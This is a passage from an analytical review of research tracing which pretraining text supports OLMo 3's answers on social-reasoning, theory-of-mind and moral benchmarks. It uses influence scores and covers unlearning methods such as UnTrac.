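To trace belief attribution in this way, a researcher would need a direction that represents what Nathan thinks, separately from where the banana is. The trace could then find relevant documents that never mention baskets. But if the direction were wrong, the trace would be wrong too. For example, a probe that had learned to detect the word "thinks" would lead to text full of that word, and the list of documents might still look plausible. Even a good direction may not affect the answer, because a model can represent a character's belief and still choose the basket for another reason. Kowal and colleagues worked with fine-tuning data and broad character traits, so it is still unclear whether the method can separate a belief from a fact across a whole pretraining corpus.

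## Which kinds of text support social reasoning in OLMo 3

Matlin and colleagues asked which categories of text in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus support the model's answers to SocialIQA, and whether the same categories support other abilities. They sorted the corpus by topic and format, scored a sample of documents from each category against four tests, and compared the averages.

### Sorting and sampling the corpus

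OLMo 3's developers repeated documents that they rated as high quality, so the pretraining mix has about 3.87 billion entries but only 1.26 billion different documents. After removing the repeats, the team labelled the web pages and PDFs with WebOrganizer, a scheme that Alexander Wettig and colleagues designed for web text. It has 24 topics, such as Health, Literature and Social Life, and 24 formats, such as News Article, Creative Writing and Customer Support. Each of the 576 combinations of topic and format is a bin. The team did not label the code, mathematics and reference collections, so the bins cover about 1.10 billion documents, or 87% of the different documents.

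Two trained classifiers assign the labels. Wettig's team tested them on pages that a much larger model had labelled confidently. The topic classifier averaged 93.5% accuracy and the format classifier 91.8%. This accuracy is enough to describe a large bin, but in a small bin mislabelled documents can outnumber those that belong there.

The bins vary widely in size. Science & Technology × Academic Writing has 44 million documents and 14% of all labelled tokens, while Social Life × Documentation has 436 documents. A random sample of a feasible size would have included fewer than 10,000 documents from 426 of the 576 bins. The team therefore took 10,000 documents from each bin, or every document from the 17 bins that had fewer. The sample contains 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

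These documents make up 0.45% of the unique documents in the mix, and computing their gradients took about 20,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, computing gradients for the whole corpus would have taken more than four million GPU-hours.

The team scored each document against each test with TrackStar and averaged the scores in each bin, letting positive and negative scores cancel. They then standardised the 576 bin averages for each test, so a bin with a score of +2 for SocialIQA is two standard deviations more supportive than the average bin.

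A negative standardised score means that a bin supports the right answers less than the average bin does, but the bin does not necessarily oppose them. Because the raw scores are centred near zero, this distinction probably matters little for the most extreme bins. Standardising also removes information about overall strength, so the two maps would have the same spread even if the corpus had far more influence on one test than on the other.

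### Four tests in a two-by-two design

SocialIQA alone could not show whether a bin supports social reasoning in particular or performance on multiple-choice tests in general, so the team added three comparison tests. The team chose these so that the four differ in subject and kind of ability.

| | Social | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA (10,000 questions) | ARC-Challenge (1,172 questions) |
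| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences (3,077 questions) | MMLU STEM (3,018 questions) |

ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions that simple methods based on searching or matching words get wrong. MMLU is a large collection of exam questions. The team used its social science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) subjects.

The design separates two explanations of SocialIQA's profile. The profile should resemble that of MMLU Social Sciences if it comes from text about people and society, and should be closer to that of ARC-Challenge if it comes from text that helps with reasoning on any subject.

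The labels are rough, since a school science question also requires factual knowledge. SocialIQA also differs from the other three in ways unrelated to the design. It has three options instead of four, and its questions are about invented people in everyday situations, while the others read like exams.

### The influence map

In the June 2026 version of the paper, Documentation is the most supportive format for all three comparison tests. Averaged over the 24 topics, it scores +2.40 for MMLU Social Sciences, +2.29 for MMLU STEM and +1.97 for ARC-Challenge, but only +0.44 for SocialIQA. Customer Support is the top format for SocialIQA, at +1.07, but is not among the top three for any other test. News articles score well below average for all four tests.

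The paper's main text names Customer Support, FAQ and Q&A Forum as the most influential formats for SocialIQA, but its ranking puts Documentation second, ahead of FAQ.

The highest-scoring bin for SocialIQA is Literature × Customer Support, at +16.0. The same bin scores −7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −1.9 for ARC-Challenge.

Matlin and colleagues compared whole profiles by calculating the correlation between each pair of tests over the 576 bins. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests draw support from the same bins in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that their profiles have no linear relationship. SocialIQA's correlations with the other three tests are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22, while the correlations among those three range from 0.76 to 0.86. By this measure, social science knowledge is closer to science than to social reasoning, so text about society does not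 explain SocialIQA's profile.

For each topic, the team also subtracted the science test's score from the social test's score, separately for reasoning and knowledge. The largest difference between the reasoning tests was 0.91, for Literature, which favoured SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge. The largest difference between the knowledge tests was 0.63, for Software Development, which favoured MMLU STEM. The team concluded from this that social and scientific reasoning differ more in the text they draw on than social and scientific knowledge do.

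Some of the topic differences are intuitive. Crime & Law and Politics favour social science knowledge over STEM knowledge, and Science & Technology favours ARC-Challenge over SocialIQA. But Travel favours ARC-Challenge most, and Sports & Fitness is the third most favourable to SocialIQA. It is hard to see why answering school science questions should depend on text about hotels and cruises, which is a reason to be careful about the more intuitive results too.

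### How much depends on one bin

With a score of +16, Literature × Customer Support accounts for 44% of all the variation in SocialIQA's profile, a very large share for one bin out of 576. The team standardised the scores, so their squares add up to 576, and the square of 16 is 256.

The effect on the correlations follows from the published numbers. If r is the correlation over all 576 bins, and a and b are the two tests' scores for one bin, then the correlation without that bin is

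(r − ab/575) / √((1 − a²/575)(1 − b²/575)).

| SocialIQA compared with | All 576 bins | Without Literature × Customer Support |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | 0.35 |

SocialIQA still differs from the other benchmarks, but by less. Matlin and colleagues argue that the whole-profile comparison shows the effect is not driven by one bin. The difference does not depend entirely on one bin, but one bin accounts for much of its size.

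The size of the remaining gap depends on a range that the paper reports inconsistently. The correlations among the three comparison tests are 0.76 to 0.86 in the text but 0.53 to 0.86 in the figure captions. The captions are probably right, because the team also reports that the average correlation among these three tests exceeds SocialIQA's average correlation with them by 0.52. SocialIQA's average is 0.12, so the other three must average about 0.64, which is impossible if none of their correlations is below 0.76. With the captions' range, leaving out the top bin shrinks the gap between SocialIQA and the least similar pair of comparison tests from 0.31 to about 0.16.

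The topic contrast is even more sensitive to the bin that combines Literature and Customer Support. Literature's lead of 0.91 is an average over 24 formats, and Customer Support contributes (16.0 + 1.9)/24, or 0.75, of it. In the other 23 formats, Literature favours SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge by an average of only 0.17. Without this bin, the largest difference between the reasoning tests is 0.67, for Travel, barely more than the 0.63 between the knowledge tests. This is a rough check, because dropping the bin would also change the standardisation and stretch SocialIQA's remaining scores by about a third. The claim that the contrast is sharper for reasoning needs a full recalculation without this bin before anyone relies on it.

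Customer Support's lead among the formats also depends on the Literature bin. Without that bin, the format's average for SocialIQA falls from +1.07 to +0.42, about level with Documentation.

The team's own confidence intervals also support this explanation. They compared SocialIQA's score for several categories with the average of the other three tests, and resampled the bins within each category to see how much the difference varied. The difference was +1.09 for Literature, with a 95% interval from +0.01 to +2.94, and +1.28 for Customer Support, with an interval from +0.20 to +3.15. Both intervals are wide, as one would expect if a single bin produced most of a category's average.

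The evidence is much stronger for two other differences. SocialIQA gets more support than the other tests from Social Life text, which covers family, friends, relationships and community (a score 0.59 higher, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.85). It gets much less support from technical documents in the Documentation category (a score 1.76 lower, with an interval from 1.27 to 2.31).

Fiction does not stand out. Creative Writing, the format that includes short stories and chapters of novels, scores close to average for SocialIQA, and its scores for the other tests are not clearly different. The name of the Literature topic can mislead, because WebOrganizer defines it as literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and the humanities. The topic does include 10.7 million stories and poems in the Literature × Creative Writing bin, but that bin is not among the top twenty for SocialIQA.

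### What the high-scoring text is like

WebOrganizer defines Customer Support as troubleshooting guides for a general audience, which does not clearly fit texts about literature. The team describes the documents in the top bin, which average 245 words, as short, dialogue-rich questions and answers of the kind found around book clubs.

The bin may consist largely of misclassified documents. It has about 34,000 documents in the full corpus, which is how many there would be if the format classifier had mistaken just 0.3% of the stories and poems in Literature × Creative Writing for customer support. The influence score would still be correct, since the model trained on these documents whatever their label. But the label would do little to explain why they score so highly, and a developer who looked for more customer support pages might find nothing similar.

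The team counted pronouns and words for mental states to describe the language in each bin. They did this after computing the influence scores, so the counts did not affect the rankings. Of the top twenty bins for SocialIQA, ten have conversational or personal formats, such as question-and-answer forums and personal profiles, and ten have documentary formats, such as manuals, legal notices and tables of data. The table gives these counts per 1,000 words for some of the twenty bins.

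| Rank and bin | Average length in words | First-person pronouns | Second-person pronouns | Mental-state words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Literature × Customer Support | 245 | 26.9 | 33.4 | 6.2 |
| 2. Industrial × Documentation | 5,738 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3. Health × Documentation | 7,473 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 9. Social Life × Q&A Forum | 1,148 | 46.4 | 30.0 | 15.6 |
| 10. Social Life × About (Personal) | 508 | 57.5 | 16.2 | 10.4 |
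| 14. Home & Hobbies × Creative Writing | 870 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Corpus average | – | 16.1 | 11.4 | 5.1 |

One would expect Social Life × Q&A Forum to help with SocialIQA, because people there describe a problem with a partner or friend and others guess what that person was thinking. Words for mental states are three times as common there as in the whole corpus. The top bin, by contrast, contains only slightly more mental-state words than average, but it stands out for how often the writer addresses the reader as "you". Three of the other conversational bins, all customer support pages, contain fewer mental-state words than average.

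Despite the even split, seven documentary bins rank between the top bin and the next conversational one. Ai2 describes SocialIQA as leaning unusually heavily on narrative and interpersonal writing, which is true relative to the other tests. But a typical manual from the industrial or health bins still scores higher for SocialIQA than a typical thread about relationships.

These manuals probably have little to do with social reasoning. Eight of the ten documentary bins are also in the top twenty for at least one of the three comparison tests, and Industrial × Documentation ranks first for all three. None of the ten conversational bins is in the top twenty for any of them. The simplest reading is that SocialIQA's profile has a documentary part, which it shares with other multiple-choice tests, and a conversational part of its own.

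It is unclear why manuals and legal notices should help with multiple-choice tests, but the answer format may explain it. The team used the multiple-choice version of the OLMES scoring standard, in which each option has a letter and the model answers with a letter. If the gradients come from that letter, then text that helps a model keep track of lettered and numbered items could support all four tests. Truncation may add to this effect. The team set a limit of 1,024 tokens with truncation switched on, so it appears that only the opening of a long manual counted, and openings often consist of headings and lists of contents. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the scoring could be repeated with gradients from the words of the right answer rather than its letter.

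### Questions the model got right and wrong

The team next divided each test's questions by whether the model had answered them correctly, computed a separate map for each group, and subtracted one from the other. A positive difference means a bin is more supportive on the questions the model got right.

The Literature × Customer Support bin again had the largest difference. On SocialIQA, it scored +17.6 for correctly answered questions and +4.5 for the others, a difference of +13.1. The difference was +6.0 on ARC-Challenge and −2.2 on both MMLU tests. Matlin and colleagues conclude that the same text separates correct reasoning from correct factual recall. Ai2 similarly reports that dialogue-rich writing was more influential on both reasoning tests than on the knowledge tests, and suggests that such writing may help with reasoning in general.

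The evidence for ARC-Challenge is weaker. The bin scores −0.8 on correctly answered questions and −6.8 on the rest, so it is below average in both cases, and the difference of +6.0 shows only that it is less so when the model is right. ARC-Challenge also has no conversational bins in its top twenty. The base model gets 83% of ARC-Challenge right, and if the Instruct model did about as well, the group of wrong answers contains only about 200 questions.

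The SocialIQA result is stronger, since the bin has above-average influence on the right answer in both groups, but it has more than one explanation. The bin may have helped the model choose correctly, or the questions the model finds easy may resemble the text in the bin, for example because they concern ordinary politeness rather than an unusual motive. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing right and wrong answers within one type of question, such as those about feelings.

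### Influence per document and total contribution

The scores describe a typical document in each bin. They do not measure the bin's total contribution to the model, which also depends on how many documents are in the bin.

The difference is huge for Literature × Customer Support. The bin's 34,000 documents average 245 words, which makes about 8 million words, or 12 million tokens. That is roughly 0.0006% of the about 2.1 trillion tokens in the labelled part of the corpus.

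Multiplying the score of 16 by 34,000 documents gives a total of about 540,000. Literature × Creative Writing has more than 300 times as many documents, so it would reach the same total with an average score of 0.05, which would be indistinguishable from zero on the map. This rough calculation treats zero on the standardised scale as no influence, which is only approximately true, but a more careful version would not close a gap this large.

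As its own check, the team weighted each bin by its number of tokens. No bin switched between supportive and opposing, but different bins ranked highest. The largest positive contributions to SocialIQA then came from large technical and tutorial bins.

Even the weighted figures only partly show where the ability came from. TrackStar's unit normalisation means the scores don't reflect how strongly a document moved the parameters. The team also counted each document once, although the average document appears about three times in the mix and the developers repeated some more than others.

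The relevant figure depends on the question. A developer deciding what to add to the next corpus would want the influence per document, which estimates the effect of adding a little more of that text. Someone asking where OLMo 3 learned to answer questions about Tracy in the elevator would want the total contribution, and 34,000 short documents are unlikely to be the main source. The published map was designed for the developer's question. The team explains that equal samples measure what each region of the corpus supports, while a proportional sample would show which regions dominate.

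### What else could set SocialIQA apart

The four tests differ in more than subject and type of ability, so some of SocialIQA's distinct profile could have other causes.

One possible confound is the style of the questions, because a gradient reflects wording and tone as well as the reasoning a question requires. SocialIQA's questions are short and informal and use first names, while the other three tests use the language of textbooks and exams. Two of those three are parts of the same collection, so their profiles would probably be similar whatever they tested. The design lacks a test that shares SocialIQA's style but not its subject, such as everyday questions about physical objects, like how to get a stain out of a shirt. If that test's profile resembled SocialIQA's, the conversational bins would have more to do with informal language than with people's minds.

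The choice of questions is another possible cause. The 10,000 SocialIQA questions came from its training split, which has been public since 2019, while the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions are the benchmark's standard test set. Developers often include public training splits in instruction-tuning data. If OLMo 3 7B Instruct had already trained on some of these questions, its gradients on them would partly reflect memorised answers, and text that supports a memorised answer need not support social reasoning. Repeating the analysis with SocialIQA's validation questions would show whether this matters. It would take little compute, because the team stored the document gradients, and computing the gradients for the questions in all the tests took only about 20 hours of GPU time.

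SocialIQA may also differ from the other tests partly because the documents' gradients came from the base model and the questions' from the Instruct model. The team did this for all four tests, so it would set SocialIQA apart only if instruction tuning changed how the model handles social questions more than how it handles science questions. That is plausible, because customer support pages, FAQs and forum threads have the same structure as the requests and replies in instruction-tuning data. The Instruct model's gradients on informal questions might therefore match such pages for reasons unrelated to what the base model learned. The most direct evidence would be the maps from the team's unpublished check, which took both gradients from the base model.

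The accounts of the study also differ on the prompts. The June paper lists three worked examples before each SocialIQA question and four before each question in the other tests. On the project website, Matlin and colleagues report five before each question in every test, but add that they computed the gradients from the questions without examples. If so, the discrepancy affects the accuracy scores but not the map.

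Outside researchers can now check much of this. In the June paper, the team said it would release only averages for each bin, but by August its data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), listed the scores of individual documents among its public files. Researchers can use these to see whether the score of +16 comes from most of the 10,000 sampled documents in the top bin or from a few hundred near-copies of one page. HCAI-Lab also gives SocialIQA's highest correlation with another test as 0.21, while the paper gives 0.22, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.

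### Other models and corpora

In June, the team had studied only one model and said it was an open question whether its findings applied to others. The August 2026 revision added two models with public training data. Comma v0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. DCLM-Baseline-7B was trained on filtered web pages from the DataComp-LM project. Matlin and colleagues report that the influence map was specific to each combination of model and corpus, but that unlearning still had a selective effect on both new models.

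The maps may differ for several reasons. The same label can cover different text in different corpora. The Common Pile excludes web pages without an open licence, so its conversational bins must come from a narrower set of sites than those in Dolma 3. A model may also learn the same skill from whatever suitable text it has, such as relationship forums in one corpus and published dialogue in another. Finally, a few unusual documents can account for much of an extreme score, which would then be unlikely to recur in a corpus that lacks them. This might be true of the score for Literature × Customer Support.

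If models can learn social reasoning from many kinds of text, then no map will identify a single source, and a developer could replace one kind with another with little loss. If the labels are the problem, a finer description of the text might reveal something the three corpora share, such as people explaining to each other why someone acted as they did. Comparing the language of the top bins across the three corpora, instead of their labels, could help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does that, the list of supportive bins applies only to OLMo 3 7B and Dolma 3, and the developer of another model would have to compute a new one.

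## Belief, emotion and moral tests traced one by one

SocialIQA mixes questions about feelings, motives and next actions, so its map cannot show whether judgements about different mental states come from the same text. Ai2 describes social reasoning as a single ability that covers beliefs, emotions, intentions and everyday moral choices. If judgements about all of these come from the same text, answers to belief tests and morality tests should trace back to similar parts of the corpus, and answers to a science test should trace back to different ones. Matlin and colleagues traced twelve more tests using the same sample of documents, and six of those tests are relevant to this prediction.

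### What the six tests ask

The sample questions here are invented, but they follow the form of each test.

*ToMBench* (2024) is the broadest. Its 2,860 questions cover six areas that psychologists distinguish in children: emotion, desire, intention, knowledge, belief and non-literal communication. Some are false-belief stories like the one about the banana. Others require the reader to interpret a hint. For example, Nadia tells her brother, who is standing by an open window, that it's freezing, and the reader must say what she wants him to do.

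NegotiationToM uses dialogues in which two campers divide up food, water and firewood. Suppose Ana says she is hiking with small children and can't run out of water, and Ben replies by offering her all the firewood. The desire question is which item Ana wants most, and the belief question is which item Ben thinks she wants most.

*SimpleToM* (2024) contains 1,147 short stories in which someone lacks a key piece of information. For example, Priya takes a sealed pot of mouldy yoghurt from a supermarket shelf and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions. In this example, they are whether Priya is likely to be aware of the mould, what she will do next, and, given that she paid for the yoghurt, whether that was reasonable.

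ETHICS has five parts, based on different ideas in moral philosophy. In the part on virtues, a question might describe Omar handing back the extra change a cashier gave him and ask whether this shows honesty. The part on justice covers reasons for treating people differently, and "I usually give my neighbour a lift, but not today, because she was wearing a green scarf" should count as unreasonable.

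MORABLES consists of 709 fables, each with a choice of morals. In one of Aesop's fables, a dog carrying meat snaps at its reflection in a river and loses the meat. The right choice would be a moral about greed.

Matlin and colleagues also grouped 1,652 MMLU questions on morality and the humanities. They don't list the subjects, but the total equals the combined size of moral scenarios, moral disputes, philosophy and business ethics. If those are the subjects, more than half of the questions are moral scenarios. Each of these gives two short first-person accounts, such as "I returned the wallet to its owner" and "I read my flatmate's diary while she was out", and the reader chooses whether the first, the second, both or neither describes something clearly wrong.

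### The above-chance rule

A question has a gradient even if the model gets it wrong. Tracing a failed test therefore finds text that would push the model towards the right answers, but it cannot show where the model learned an ability it doesn't have. So Matlin and colleagues measured accuracy first and treated a trace as evidence about an ability only where the model beat chance. They gave more weight to tests the model passed by a wide margin.

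| Test or part of a test | Questions | Accuracy | Chance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 2,860 | 64.1% | 33.3% | Main evidence |
| MMLU moral subjects | 1,652 | 53.3% | 25.0% | Main evidence |
| NegotiationToM, desire and belief | 28,560 | 43.0% | 20.0% | Main evidence |
| SimpleToM, mental state | 1,147 | 68.5% | 50.0% | Supporting |
| ETHICS without justice | 17,263 | 56.6% | 50.0% | Secondary |
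| MORABLES | 709 | 26.0% | 20.0% | Secondary |
| SimpleToM, behaviour | 1,147 | 49.3% | 50.0% | Failed |
| SimpleToM, judgement | 1,147 | 45.6% | 50.0% | Failed |
| ETHICS, justice | 2,704 | 42.6% | 50.0% | Failed |

The rule removes two thirds of SimpleToM and one of the five parts of ETHICS, but it still lets through some weak results. The model's 26% on MORABLES is what it would score if it knew 7.5% of the answers and guessed the rest, so the map for MORABLES mostly reflects questions the model could not answer. The equivalent share of known answers is 13% for the rest of ETHICS and 46% for ToMBench. A chance level of 50% also assumes that "yes" and "no" are right equally often, but "no" is right more often in the ETHICS virtue questions because most of the traits offered don't fit the story.

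The failed questions show why such a rule is necessary. For SimpleToM's behaviour and judgement questions, twelve of the twenty most supportive bins have conversational or personal formats, including reviews, stories and forum threads. These seem a much more plausible source of social reasoning than the bins for the mental-state questions, which are mostly legal notices, manuals and academic papers. Without the accuracy figures, a reader could easily conclude that the conversational and personal texts gave the model an ability it lacks.

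### Naming a belief without predicting the act

SimpleToM tests the two parts of theory of mind, attribution and prediction, separately. OLMo 3 often recognises that Priya doesn't know about the mould in the yoghurt, but it does no better than chance at predicting whether she will pay for it.

Larger models have shown the same gap. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the leading models in the original SimpleToM experiments scored above 95% on the mental-state questions, below 50% on behaviour and below 25% on judgement. Asking the models to adopt different personas made little difference in *SimpleToM*. The first question that the best models got wrong varied widely from one kind of story to another.

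The SimpleToM map therefore covers only the first step, saying what Priya knows. Text that helps a model do this may not help it predict what she will do, and nobody can trace that second step to its source in a model that fails at it.

The 95% interval for the judgement score (42.7% to 48.5%) lies entirely below chance, so the score needs its own explanation. The model may be judging Priya by what the reader knows. If it fails to account for her not knowing that the yoghurt is mouldy, it would call her decision to buy it unreasonable.

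The model may simply lean towards negative answers. The person in every story lacks the key information, so the right answer appears always to be "no" to the first question and "reasonable" to the third. A model with a general preference for negative answers would beat chance on the first and fall below it on the third, as OLMo 3 did. The preference would have to be weaker on the third (judgement) question, because a model that gave the negative answer 68.5% of the time to both would score only 31.5% on the third. Without stories in which the person does know, we can't tell how much of the 68.5% comes from attributing a mental state.

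### The text that supports nearly every test

Matlin and colleagues ranked bins by their number of positive scores on twelve social tests, including SocialIQA and MMLU Social Sciences. The top bins are mostly documentation and legal notices, with some academic writing and data tables. Politics × Documentation has a positive score on all twelve tests and is at least one standard deviation above the average bin on eleven.

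These bins support science questions just as well. Politics × Documentation averages +3.47 on the social tests and +3.57 on the science tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM. Industrial × Legal Notices averages +2.49 on the social tests and +4.63 on the science tests. Across the eight bins in the team's table, the social average exceeds the science average by at most 0.08.

The twenty most supportive bins for each test lead to the same conclusion. The next table shows how many of these have conversational or personal formats, and how many are also in the top twenty for MMLU STEM.

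| Test | Most supportive bin | Conversational or personal | Shared with MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Literature × Customer Support | 10 | 6 |
| ToMBench | Health × Documentation | 1 | 16 |
| NegotiationToM | Politics × Documentation | 2 | 14 |
| SimpleToM, mental state | Literature × Customer Support | 1 | 8 |
| MMLU moral subjects | Literature × Customer Support | 1 | 12 |
| ETHICS without justice | Industrial × Documentation | 1 | 12 |
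| MORABLES | Politics × Legal Notices | 2 | 12 |

ToMBench shares 16 of its top twenty bins with a science exam, but only 14 with NegotiationToM (the other large test of mental states) and 9 with SocialIQA. Nine of SocialIQA's ten conversational and personal bins, including Social Life × Q&A Forum, are not in the top twenty for any of the other six tests. The exception is Literature × Customer Support.

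The top bins suggest that SocialIQA is unusual even among social tests. They don't support Matlin and colleagues' conclusion that the contrast between social and scientific tests holds across this wider set. The team also describes the shared bins in its appendix as broadly supportive rather than specifically social. The tests may share only their multiple-choice format, which may also explain the manuals in SocialIQA's profile. The ToMBench results call for extra caution because the topics with the highest influence scores were not the ones whose unlearning did the most damage.

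The tests differ in the details. Legal notices make up five of the nine most supportive bins for SimpleToM's mental-state questions, but only four of the top twenty for ToMBench. A second method, which considers only the documents that ranked highest for individual questions, gave a different leading bin for each of eleven tests. For ToMBench this was Health × FAQ, for NegotiationToM History × Content Listing, and for MORABLES Software Development × Spam. There is no obvious reason why software advertising would help a model find the moral of a fable. These differences could easily be noise, and they are poor evidence that each judgement has its own source.

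The moral test MoralExceptQA has a very different profile. Its questions are about whether it is acceptable to break a rule in an unusual case, such as jumping a queue in an emergency. Half of its top twenty bins are conversational or personal, none is in the top twenty for MMLU STEM, and the first two are about Social Life. This would fit the idea that both people and models learn about exceptions to everyday rules from everyday talk. But the test has only 148 questions, and its most supportive bin, Social Life × Documentation, is the smallest of the 576. That bin also ranks second for both ETHICS justice and the failed SimpleToM questions.

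### Two customer support bins with opposite effects

Literature × Customer Support is the best remaining candidate for a shared social source. It has the highest average score of the bins listed, +4.69, across the six tests that the team treats as main evidence, which also include tests of social bias, ambiguous pronouns and implied meaning. Its scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4.22, and it is not in the top twenty for NegotiationToM. It also ranks first for ETHICS justice, on which the model does worse than chance, so a high score for this bin does not show that the model can answer the questions.

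The most negative bin on the same list is History × Customer Support, at −9.26. Its documents are about as short as those in the Literature bin (288 words on average, compared with 245), and documents in both bins address the reader as "you" far more often than the corpus as a whole. If short, conversational text supported these tests because of its style, both bins should score well.

Something more specific to each bin must explain the difference. It could be near-copies of a few pages, as it could be for the Literature bin's SocialIQA score, especially since the History bin contains only 7,740 documents.

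### Tracing moral answers by their wording

Another way to trace a moral judgement is to search the training data for phrases that appear in the model's response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a tool called OLMoTrace to do this for OLMo-2-32B, a larger model from the previous generation.

The matches were sparse and came from varied sources that differed between languages. They were concentrated in the model's reasoning and explanations rather than in its final decisions. A relatively large share came from text used in the later stages of training, but *One Model, Many Morals* cautions that this may reflect how the model expresses moral reasoning rather than where it acquired the underlying knowledge.

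Searching the training data for phrases can trace the way a model talks about right and wrong, but a one-word verdict contains almost nothing to match. Influence scores apply to the verdict, but they don't cover the later stages of training, which contained many of the matching explanations. Neither result points to a single body of moral text.

### Questions that would separate belief, emotion and intention

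The existing tests cannot show whether the three kinds of judgement share a source, because none of the maps isolates them. Emotion has no map of its own because the team averaged the questions about feelings in SocialIQA and ToMBench with all the others. NegotiationToM has questions about intentions, but the team did not score them.

In most of the moral tests, the model gives a verdict, which it can reach without considering anyone's intention. Reading a flatmate's diary, for example, is wrong with almost any motive. The whistleblower study also showed that models' judgements of a person's character can match human judgements even when the models attribute different motives, so a verdict and an attributed intention may come from different sources.

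*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) is a better starting point. It tests whether models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and for understanding implied meaning. Accuracy on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68 across 48 open models, and the researchers describe their overall results as suggestive evidence for shared mechanisms. Shared mechanisms wouldn't show that both abilities come from the same training text, since a model could learn one mechanism from many kinds of text.

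The test questions from Tsvilodub and colleagues are more useful here than their conclusion. Separate sets cover false beliefs, communicative intent, beliefs in economic games and moral intent, each with control questions that don't require the ability being tested. GPT-5 wrote 100 new items for each condition, which reduces the risk that the items were already in a model's training data. No set tests emotion on its own, although the economic games involve it.

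A query set for tracing could repeat one story, changing one detail each time. Suppose Marta gives her colleague Jonas a slice of cake that contains nuts, and she knows he is allergic to them.

- For belief, the label on the cake either lists nuts or wrongly says there are none. The question is whether Marta thinks the cake contains nuts.
- For intention, the label is accurate in both versions. Marta either wants Jonas to miss a meeting or has forgotten about his allergy for the moment. The question is whether she meant to make him ill.
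- For emotion, the label is wrong, and Jonas either falls ill or leaves the cake untouched. The question is how Marta feels when she learns what was in it.

The test would include a separate question about whether Marta did something wrong, so that moral verdicts are not confused with judgements about intentions. It would also include a question about whether the cake really contains nuts, as the factual control.

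The two versions in each pair have almost the same wording but different right answers. Researchers could therefore subtract one version from the other, as with the two banana questions, to remove influence unrelated to the mental state. "Yes" and "no" should each be right half the time, so that a bias towards either answer doesn't raise a model's score.

Researchers would also need to measure the noise in these maps. They could split the belief questions into two random halves, map each half and correlate the two maps. If the halves correlate at 0.6, and the belief and intention maps also correlate at about 0.6, there is no sign that belief and intention draw on different text. If the belief and intention maps correlate at only 0.1, they probably do. Without this comparison, a low correlation could just mean that there were too few questions.

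The above-chance rule would still apply to each kind of question. OLMo 3 7B cannot reliably predict what Priya will do with the yoghurt, so it may well fail the questions about Marta's intention too. If it does, researchers would have to trace a more capable open model, which would take much more computation.

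## How unlearning tests whether training text matters

Influence scores are predictions computed from gradients at a model's existing parameters, without changing the model. In unlearning, researchers intervene by training the model further so that it gets worse at predicting chosen text, called the forget set, and then measure which test scores fall. Matlin and colleagues describe their influence scores as "associational" because they involve no such intervention, and use unlearning to check them.

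Neither procedure gives the same result as retraining without the text. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the trained model is θ = 3, retraining without the 6 gives 1.5, and the influence function predicts 2. To unlearn the 6, we can repeatedly move θ in the direction that raises the loss on it. With a step size of 0.1, θ goes to 2.7, 2.37, 2.01, 1.61 and then 1.17, passing both the prediction and the retrained value. Because the loss on the 6 has no upper limit, θ would keep falling forever, so the result of unlearning depends on what stops it.

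The gap between unlearning and retraining is wider for a language model. Matlin and colleagues used forget sets of 2,000 or 200 documents from a corpus of 1.26 billion. Retraining without that few documents would almost certainly leave every test score unchanged. Unlearning them can still lower a score, because it disrupts whatever the model uses to predict them, much of which the model learned from millions of similar documents. So the forget set is best understood as a sample of a kind of text.

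### Gradient ascent and UnTrac

The simplest form of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step and moves the parameters along the gradient:

θ_new = θ + η∇L(z, θ),

where z is a batch from the forget set and η is the step size. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, turned this into an attribution method, UnTrac. They unlearn one training dataset and define its influence as the resulting rise in the loss on a test.

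Influence functions are closely related to unlearning. If unlearning is a single small step on the whole dataset, the rise in test loss is roughly the step size η times the dot product of the dataset's gradient and the test loss's gradient. If the step also multiplies the dataset's gradient by the inverse Hessian, the result is the influence function. UnTrac takes many steps and computes a new gradient after each one, whereas an influence function extrapolates from the starting point.

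UnTrac needs a separate run for every dataset, or 576 runs for a corpus with 576 bins. UnTrac-Inv needs only one run per test, in which it unlearns the test questions and records how much the loss rises on each training dataset. For a small step, the rise in loss depends on the dot product of the test and dataset gradients, which is the same in either order. The effect of unlearning the test on a dataset's loss therefore approximates the effect of unlearning that dataset on the test loss. The approximation gets worse as the parameters move, so Isonuma and Titov took only five steps, each on 256 test examples.

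### How closely UnTrac matched retraining

Isonuma and Titov checked both methods against retraining. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on eight datasets, including books, news and Wikipedia, then retrained it without each dataset in turn. They kept the number of training steps constant, so that a large dataset would not seem influential just because leaving it out shortened the training. They measured the probability the model assigned to toxic language, gender-stereotyped sentences and false answers to questions.

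The table shows how well each method's estimates correlated with the effects of retraining. The influence function shown is the version that did better on average of the two tested.

| Test | Dataset sizes | Influence function | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Equal | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gender bias | Equal | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| False answers | Equal | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
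| Toxic language | Unequal | −0.34 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gender bias | Unequal | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| False answers | Unequal | −0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

UnTrac's correlations are all positive and average 0.44, compared with 0.10 for the influence function. That is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between datasets, and there were only eight datasets to compare.

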